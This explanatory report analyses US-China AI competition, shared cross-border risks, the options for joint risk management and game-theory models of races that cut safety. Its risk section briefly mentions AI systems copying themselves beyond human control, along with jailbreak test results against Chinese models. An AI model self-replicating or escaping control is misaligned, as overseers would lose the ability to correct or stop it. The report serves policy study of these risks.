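# Whether AI competition between the United States and China can be combined with joint risk management

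## What the two countries compete over and which risks they share

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). They compete for the lead, and both governments count on AI for economic growth and military strength. They also face some of the same dangers. In May 2026 their presidents agreed that the two governments should hold talks on AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

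Whether rivals can compete in AI and manage its risks jointly depends on what they compete for and what they would do together. Joint risk management is anything two rival states do together to reduce dangers from AI, from exchanging warnings to accepting verified limits. An AI race is a contest in which each side speeds up development because it expects a large gain from being ahead or a large loss from being behind. Competition is broader than a race, because two countries can compete for customers or scientific prestige without either hurrying for fear of the other.

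### The things they compete for

The most visible contest is over frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. American companies lead, and Kyle Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind. But Chinese companies doubled their output of notable models to 30 in 2025, compared with 50 from American companies, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026).

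Chips and data centres supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's figures, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion over three years. Washington also restricts what China can buy through export controls, government rules on which chips, tools or technologies companies may sell or make available abroad. Chinese laboratories have responded by getting more out of each chip. Some have also turned to distillation, training one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Chinese chipmakers have won back much of their home market, holding nearly 41% of it in 2025.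 Before 2023, the American company Nvidia had held 90% or more.

China has the advantage in electricity, which data centres need. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American AI companies warn of a power bottleneck. China is also ahead on some measures of AI use in industry. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest reporting period, compared with 34,200 in the United States, although robot installations are only a rough measure of AI use because many factory robots follow fixed programs. In self-driving cars, Chan considers the American companies Waymo and Tesla the leaders. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that China leads in the number of patents and the United States in high-impact patents.

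The two countries also compete for foreign customers, and which one leads depends on the measure. Many Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models for free. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. American companies mostly sell access to closed models, and they earn far more. Governments also court customers. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

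Military use of AI is harder to assess from outside. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from just before the May summit, Hass and Chan say China is watching how American forces use AI in current conflicts while speeding up its own military development. They see a danger that both militaries will adopt AI as fast as they can and skimp on precautions and human oversight.

Chan says China is running "several different AI races". He thinks the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. But Chinese policymakers care more about cheap models, wide adoption and machines that work in the physical world. A country can be well ahead in one of these races and behind in another.

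### Which dangers cross borders

In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Daniel Castro (2025) distinguishes AI risks that stay within one country from those that cross borders. Castro is vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, and published the article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. He says a self-driving car that malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco does local damage, as do biased algorithms and privacy problems, which each country can handle through its own regulations and liability rules. But a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks endangers people everywhere, whichever country built it.

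Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions, is one of the cross-border risks. A system that could copy itself between data centres over the internet could spread from one country to another. In a September 2025 safety framework, Chinese authorities raised the possibility of AI replicating itself beyond human control. Christina Knight and Scott Singer point out in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) that people in Silicon Valley share the concern. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that, unless the two powers work together, the winner of the race could be AI itself.

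Misuse is deliberate harmful use of an AI system by a person, group or state. When the user is a terrorist group or a criminal network, both countries are potential targets, and safeguards in one country do little good if the attacker can turn to a laxer model from the other. Hass and Chan call this "safety arbitrage". Knight and Singer cite US government research in which a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave harmful answers 94% of the time when testers used standard tricks for getting around safeguards, against 8% for comparable American models. Chan adds that an attacker could spread requests across American and Chinese models so that no single company could easily detect the misuse.

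Both countries also face the risk of military misunderstanding. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing expects that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from an unintended escalation or a deliberate attack (Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*). If an AI system broke into a foreign network by accident, the other country could respond as though someone had ordered the attack.

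Some harms are hard to classify as either local or cross-border. Castro counts deepfakes in domestic politics as a local problem. Xiao, however, includes large-scale disinformation among the dangers that spread across borders, and Knight and Singer include realistic deepfakes. Both views can be right, depending on whether the creator and the audience live in the same country.

Whether the two countries share a risk depends on whom a failure would harm. If a Chinese company's self-driving taxis crash, they hurt Chinese passengers, so Beijing has strong reason to fix the fault without American help. American carmakers might even gain customers. If a Chinese model helps someone build a pathogen, Americans may die from it, and Washington has no authority over the company that released the model. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who caused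 it. With risks of this kind, unlike the taxi crashes, each government gains from better precautions in the other country, even where it would otherwise be glad to see the other fail.

A danger that crosses the border justifies joint action only if both sides would rather avoid it. A cyberattack that one government launches against the other with AI doesn't qualify, because the attacker counts it as a success. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) draw a similar line in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want talks to cover cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI systems, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models.

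### Five levels of joint risk management

Two governments that recognise a shared danger still have to decide how much to do about it together. Their options fall into five levels, ordered roughly by how much each side must expose itself to or rely on the other.

1. Exchanging warnings. One government tells the other about a serious event involving an AI system, over a direct line known as an incident channel. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to set one up, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Each side gives up some secrecy, since a warning admits that something went wrong and may show where its systems are weak.

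2. Exchanging safety knowledge. During the Cold War American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats these devices, permissive action links, as a case in which both sides gained. A rival who shares knowledge gives up know-how and cannot be sure what the other will do with it. Much of the exchange on AI so far has taken place in track two talks, which are unofficial meetings of scholars, scientists and former officials. In "track 1.5" talks serving officials also take part.

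3. Adopting similar safeguards separately. He Jiankui, a scientist in China, caused an international outcry in 2018 when he revealed that he had altered the genes of twin babies in secret. China then outlawed unauthorised editing of heritable human genes, and many of its written rules now match those of Europe and North America, Knight and Singer report. For AI, Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel". No secrets need change hands. What each country gives up is speed and some freedom to release products, with no promise that the other will do the same.

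4. Agreeing limits on trust. Each side promises not to do something and takes the other's word for it. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a statement that Biden's former national security adviser describes in Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Each side gives up an option and runs the risk that the other secretly keeps it.

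5. Agreeing limits that each side can check. Verification is the means by which one side checks that the other keeps an agreement. An example would be a ceiling on the compute a developer may use to train one model, with foreign inspectors in the data centres. The example is hypothetical, because the United States and China have no such agreement on AI. Each side would give up the option itself and also let a rival look into some of its most valuable facilities.

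The order is only rough. A country gives up almost nothing by making an unverified promise if neither side wanted to do what it forbids, while a safeguard that delays a profitable product by six months can be expensive, even though no foreign country has a say in it. People who favour joint risk management also disagree about which level to pursue. Hass and Chan discuss non-binding guidelines, limited sharing of information about misuse and an emergency hotline, none of which requires broad trust. They doubt that either side would accept binding limits on its military capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practices and warn against anything like an arms-control deal, whereas Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urge President Donald Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China.

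### The main answers

Knight and Singer argue that the United States and China can compete and cooperate at the same time. They compare the two countries to Boeing and Airbus, the American and European aircraft makers, which compete for orders while following shared safety standards. The comparison shows that rivals can share safety standards and still compete fiercely. It is less useful for understanding how to establish those standards, because aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft whatever its maker thinks, and no authority has such power over the two countries. Knight and Singer rely on self-interest instead, and they would have each side share how it looks for dangers but not what it finds.

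A second answer is that a race prevents any serious cooperation. Much depends on whether politicians present AI to the public mainly as a source of growth, services and national strength, as a source of harm that governments must prevent, or as a technology in which a rival's lead is the main danger. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), talk of an arms race with China has already led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. A government that will not restrain its own companies for fear of falling behind seems unlikely to restrain them by agreement with its rival. From the Chinese side, Xiao similarly argues that if governments treat every advance as one side's gain and the other's loss, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when they need it most. Still, this argument is much stronger against agreed limits than against a telephone line for emergencies.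 *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that if racing is dangerous even for the winner, governments that come to understand this have a strong incentive to stop racing and cooperate.

Others object that cooperation helps the rival more than it reduces risk. RAND warns that safety technology is often dual-use, meaning it can also serve other purposes. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and perhaps a better weapon. Former American officials have replied that talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (reported in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Beijing presumably learns about the United States from the same talks, so the strength of this reply depends on which side learns more.

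The last answer is that a lead is the best protection. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But he said in the same interview that competition would not affect the two presidents' new understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. Relying on a lead makes sense if the danger comes from the rival's models. It offers much less protection against loss of control, since the model that people can no longer stop might be the leader's own.

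## How a race can lead both sides to cut safety

A leading country's risk of losing control of its own AI depends partly on how much time its developers spend on precautions while a rival is catching up. Researchers study this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models leave out nearly everything that distinguishes the United States and China from other rivals, but researchers can use them to work out when each side does best by cutting safety, even though both end up worse off if both do so.

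### How much safety a lead allows

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

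A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader has an advantage of D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the trailing team has two options.

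- It can accept defeat. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, so the trailing team expects s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader, cutting its own safety until it wins. It has to make up for its lower capability, so its safety must be just below s − D, and that is also roughly what it can expect to get.

Undercutting is worthwhile only if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later derived the trailing team's choice as well, which is to set its safety at (1 − e) times the leader's. This keeps the trailing team so close behind that the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

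With a lead of D = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Trailing team's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

To check the middle row, suppose the leader chose 0.7 instead of 0.5. The trailing team would get 0.42 by accepting defeat and almost 0.5 by undercutting, so it would undercut.

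In the bottom row, both teams still compete and want to win, yet there is no disaster. The difference comes from how bad it is to lose safely, compared with the size of the lead. At maximum enmity, the leader would need D = 1 for the same result, a lead so large that the trailing team couldn't close it even by dropping every precaution. Nobody can measure e or D for the United States and China, so the formula gives no forecast, but it does suggest that making defeat more bearable can improve safety as much as extending a lead.

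### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity, each with a capability anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know both. A team that sees a rival right behind it has a much clearer reason to cut safety than one that doesn't know its own capability, which can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or just make a victory it would have had anyway more dangerous.

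Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. With five teams instead of two, the same formulas give a 60% chance of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 67% in the other two cases. But extra teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

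These results depend on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues gave the team with the lower score some chance of winning too. They call how much a small lead matters "decisiveness". In their formula, a lead of 0.2 in score gives a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 77% at 6 and 98% at 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by more.

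Whether openness helps also depends on decisiveness. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities when decisiveness is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that. Openness has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are level cut safety drastically.

The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American and British governments were in a hurry. In 1945 the United States tested the bomb even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, an outcome their calculations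 had shown to be improbable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the missile race of the 1950s as an example. The US Air Force wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and by the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the claim that secrecy can frighten a state into racing. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the United States responded mainly by building more missiles, while the model is about building one thing less carefully. The researchers also picked their cases as illustrations, so the cases don't test the model against races in which it might have failed.

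AI development seems neither fully secret nor fully open. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current methods of assessing its capabilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could see the same published test results and disagree about who is ahead.

### Why better safety technology can increase the danger

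Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found conditions under which safety research makes a race more dangerous. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each step a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can then use it without risk, but its rival may win first. Both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

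In one example, enmity is fairly low (0.3), one state is a step ahead, and deploying a version one step below the best a state can build carries a 5% risk of disaster. The states' choices then depend on how risky the most powerful version is.

- If that risk is above about 20%, both states wait. They deploy only the modest version, and only if the trailing state catches up.
- If it is below about 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have straight away.

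Suppose safety research cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%. The overall chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4% to about 17%, because although each use is less dangerous than before, the states now take a risk they used to avoid. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Similarly, some drivers follow the car ahead more closely when they get better brakes.

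The effect ends once both states are deploying their most powerful versions, because any further improvement in safety then lowers the overall risk. This situation is more common between bitter rivals, so the warning applies more to moderate ones. Stafford and colleagues therefore don't oppose safety research. They suggest that scientists might sometimes hold back a partial improvement until it cuts the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

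In the same model, a moderate lead can be more dangerous than a tie if enmity is high and the trailing state's weaker technology still has a decent chance of working. The trailing state then gambles on technology it barely understands, whereas if it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. If it is hopelessly behind, it gives up and the danger falls.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about safety research. They model two companies that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. The companies risk disaster whenever the more advanced one is ahead of that knowledge. In this model, faster progress in safety encourages restraint because a company that pauses waits less time for safety to catch up.

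The two results are compatible. Safety research that makes it less dangerous to deploy a system today can tempt a state to stop waiting, while research that shortens the wait reduces what a state loses by being patient. A real discovery could do both, and it would be hard to predict which effect would be larger.

Safety work that reduces risk may not slow the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies advancing from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. In the main scenario, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every company had to devote 25% of its compute to safety research, instead of 5%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. A common limit on how much compute each company uses to make AI more capable would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%.

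The comparison between these percentages matters more than their levels, which shouldn't be read as estimates of the real danger. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. In his model, safety audits don't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from speed.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The models so far mostly cover how carefully or how quickly rivals develop AI, but governments may also have to decide whether to build a particular system at all. People who consider a race unavoidable often describe this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this argument formally. A country sees defeat by its rival as an immediate threat and misaligned AI as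 a later one, so it values relative capability above safety, and both countries end up with as little safety as they can get away with.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this holds only if the danger is small. For illustration, suppose a country's payoff is 10 for winning, −10 for losing, −90 for a disaster, and 0 if nobody builds the system. If both countries build it, each has an even chance of winning. The first number in each cell is the American payoff, and the second is the Chinese one.

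If a new system has a 5% chance of causing disaster, the expected payoffs are:

| | China pauses | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **US builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This model of the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by building and 0 by pausing. If China builds, the United States gets −4.5 by building and −14 by pausing. The United States therefore builds whatever China does, and China reasons the same way, so each gets −4.5 when both would prefer the 0 they would get if both paused.

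If the chance of disaster is 20%, the payoffs change:

| | China pauses | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **US builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now the United States does best to pause if China pauses, and to build if China builds. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side cooperates if it expects the other to. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the other to chase a rabbit does better to chase one too. Pausing together and racing together are both stable outcomes.

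The switch comes at the probability of disaster where a country that builds alone would expect neither gain nor loss. If W is the value of winning and L is the size of the loss from a disaster, that probability is W/(W + L). The threshold is 10% if the loss is nine times the value of winning, 1% if it is 99 times, and 50% if the two are equal.

What talks can accomplish depends on the type of game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is useless even if the other side believes it, because a country that trusts its rival to pause gains most by building. Talks can still help if they lead to penalties or rewards that change the payoffs. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines one such bargain, in which the trailing country gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for coming first is large,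 the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries.

In the stag hunt, each side races only because it expects the other to, so information about the other's intentions can be enough to stop the race. The greater the danger, the less reassurance a country needs. With a 20% chance of disaster, the United States does best to pause if it thinks China is at least 45% likely to pause too. At 12%, just above the threshold, it would have to be more than 80% confident. Ordinary diplomacy might provide 45% confidence, but more than 80% probably requires some way of checking what China is doing.

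Talks can also change which game the two sides think they are playing by changing their estimates of the risk. If Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing puts it at 5%, Beijing will build regardless of what it expects Washington to do, and Washington will build because it expects Beijing to. Knowing each other's intentions wouldn't help them, but evidence that persuaded Beijing the risk was 20% would. This is a reason for scientists to discuss the dangers before diplomats discuss limits.

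#### Does a larger disaster deter anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a larger disaster does not restrain a race, because a catastrophe that strikes everyone appears equally in all the players' payoffs and so cancels out of the decision to wait or go ahead. The right-hand column of the second table shows how this can happen. If China builds, the risk of disaster lowers the United States' payoff by 18 points whether it builds or pauses. Pausing is 8 points worse than building, and would still be 8 points worse if the disaster were ten times as bad.

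In the left-hand column, the disaster does not cancel out of the comparison, because it does not happen if both sides pause. So the disagreement is about whether it is possible for nobody to build, at least for a time. The stag hunt doesn't apply for someone who is sure that the rival will go ahead, however frightening the technology, but someone who thinks the rival might stop has to take the size of the disaster into account.

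Other researchers have studied when each of the two games applies. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. Both tend to accelerate if the gains from being first exceed the perceived risks. If the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

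Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. They argue that the usual reasons for racing also count against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a race also raises the risk of war between the great powers and of losing control of the technology.

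Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out the boundary for a race to superintelligence. They assume that a system built in a race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, and one built after a pause has none. For two equally capable countries, a winner that takes everything and little doubt that the technology is possible, their formulas give these results:

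- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each country pauses even if the other races.

There are also conditions under which a country that is well ahead pauses while the trailing country races, hoping to overtake it. Talks that only build trust wouldn't solve this, because the trailing country races even when it is sure the leader will hold back.

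All of this depends on how leaders value the outcomes, which may differ from how their citizens would. A reader of the LessWrong essay objected that fast progress in AI could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The author agreed that heads of AI companies might think this way but doubted that government leaders do.

### What changes when the assumptions change

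In most of these models, each side makes a single choice that it cannot take back. Fudenberg and Koh drop this assumption and find that the outcome still depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, or pattern of behaviour that neither company would want to leave. At medium risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. At high risk, only restraint is. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

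The ability to react also changes how information affects a race. A company that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a pause more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of a rival tends to increase the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what they later see. Openness is more likely to help between two countries that watch each other for years, though it could still provoke a sprint if it revealed that they were level near the end of the race.

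The assumption of one winner is harder to judge. A second country might finish its own system after losing, or cause an accident while testing it. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the loser's tests to add to the danger, overall risk rises, because each state's precautions now protect against only part of the danger and it invests less in them. The LessWrong essay, in its author's reply to readers, draws a more hopeful conclusion from a similar change. If even a losing country's system could cause a disaster, a country that pauses alone removes one source of danger, and at high enough risk it would pause whatever its rival did. The conclusions differ because the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model always take part in the race, while the essay's countries can stay out.

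The race may also have no single prize. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that scholars tend not to regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy and isn't one weapon. If the country in second place still gets much of the benefit, both countries have less reason to cut safety. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a stable joint pause from 1.6 to 0.8. The models can't be used to determine whether the real rivalry has a decisive prize.

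Safety work doesn't always slow a team down either. Researchers call the loss of speed an "alignment tax", and Armstrong and colleagues set it at one unit of capability for each unit of safety. If the tax were half as high, the leader in the worked example could maintain twice the safety at maximum enmity, 0.4 instead of 0.2. With no tax, neither team would have a reason to cut safety. Some safety work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, probably comes close to this, but it is much harder to test a model for months before release without losing speed. Favouring safety methods that cause little delay could make races somewhat safer without anyone's agreement.

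Finally, the models treat each country as one player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments consist of many people with their own contests to win, and that an American administration faces a presidential election every four years. A policy that would benefit the country over 20 years may not appeal to a party that could lose office in two.

Competition between companies matters at least as much as competition between countries. The three companies in Gan's model would race even without a foreign rival, and in his main scenario the contest between them accounts for 65% of the extra danger from racing rather than following a common rule. This result depends partly on how he set up the model. He assumed that racing companies put half their compute into making AI more capable, then set the strength of the contest to match that figure. The share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe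 at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

He also finds that when one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partway, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. If that is right, a promise of restraint between Washington and Beijing would do little unless each government also held its own companies to it.

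## Whether the United States and China are racing, and what a lead is worth

In most models of an AI race, both sides want the same prize and hurry to get it before the other does. American officials describe the contest with China in much the same way. The Chinese government mostly doesn't, although some of China's largest AI companies are trying to build the same technology as their American rivals.

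### The American case for a decisive lead

In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", and he ranked it above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In 2024, before the present administration took office, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before anyone else.

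Such statements make sense if the leader gains an advantage that its rival can never overcome. AI systems already help with AI research, and once they can do most of it, each generation might build the next one faster. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. A country that entered it six months ahead could come out with technology its rival would need years to match. It might then be able to find and destroy its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops any retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made this case in a widely read series of essays in 2024, expected a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

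*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for such an advantage. AI has to improve in a sudden leap, because other countries can keep up with gradual progress. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country can't dictate terms to a rival that can still destroy its cities. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the second condition would be met, because he thinks nuclear powers could protect their forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

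The economic case for a lead depends on neither condition. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. A country with far more data centres could grow faster for years without any intelligence explosion. But this is a weaker reason to put speed ahead of safety, because a country that comes second in economic growth still grows and can try again.

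### What China is aiming at

In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) reports that an AI expert from a leading Chinese university told a meeting in Tokyo that hundreds of small and medium-sized companies were competing to sell AI with immediate benefits, with a strong emphasis on robotics and manufacturing. The expert said there was some interest in AGI, but it did not drive Communist Party policy or the decisions of most investors.

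One unnamed expert at a meeting held to promote cooperation is weak evidence, but official Chinese statements are similar. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China said it hoped AI would "empower all industries" and help the Global South close the digital divide. The Chinese magazine Wenhua Zongheng recalls these aims in its preface to a translated American report on the dangers of Chinese AI, republished by the website Huxiu as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The magazine tells readers to treat the report critically, as a product of confrontational thinking that American hawks use to lobby for holding China down.

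The same preface also welcomes the spread of Chinese AI models, 5G networks and solar power because it is starting to break an American monopoly over global infrastructure. That is a competitive aim, even if it doesn't concern superintelligence. Chinese state media also track the gap with the United States. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3%, "the lowest on record".

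The companies are harder to reconcile with the view that China is interested only in practical uses. Kulacki's expert acknowledged that the large Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only the beginning and superintelligence the ultimate goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* refers to news reports of such statements, but concludes that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence.

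It is unclear how far China's focus on applications is a choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy. If Chinese leaders prefer practical AI, they might keep pursuing it even with better chips, but if Chinese laboratories are holding back because they lack compute, more chips could turn them into full competitors for superintelligence. A lack of compute clearly constrains some of them. In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* contrasted the popular picture of China closing in on the United States with the more sober view of people in the Chinese industry.

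#### Can talk of a race start one?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The story could still be true, but its American origin is a good reason to ask what evidence its promoters have, particularly because much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), by the analyst Paul Triolo, also rejects the idea of a winnable race.

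*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* draws on both men's work and adds evidence from what governments do. Neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its chip restrictions and has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to do this if it believed that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory.

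American rhetoric could still produce a race. If American officials keep saying that the winner will dominate the world, Chinese officials have reason to fear an American victory and speed up their own AI development. Americans could then point to the Chinese effort as proof that they were right. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that American speeches have changed how much China spends on frontier models, and Chinese companies might want superintelligence for the same commercial reasons as American ones.

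The evidence for a race between companies, including Chinese companies, is stronger than the evidence for a race between the two governments. The US government says it is racing but sometimes acts otherwise. The Chinese government competes hard but hasn't publicly committed to reaching superintelligence first. This leaves more room for joint risk management than the American speeches suggest, though less than there would be if China had no interest in frontier AI.

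### How large the gap is

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said in October 2026 that the American lead was about six months (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put it at six to nine months (*America and China*, Freedom Frequency). The American report that Huxiu republished gives a range of three to 12 months. The gap may be growing again. Ahmed writes that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, 2026).

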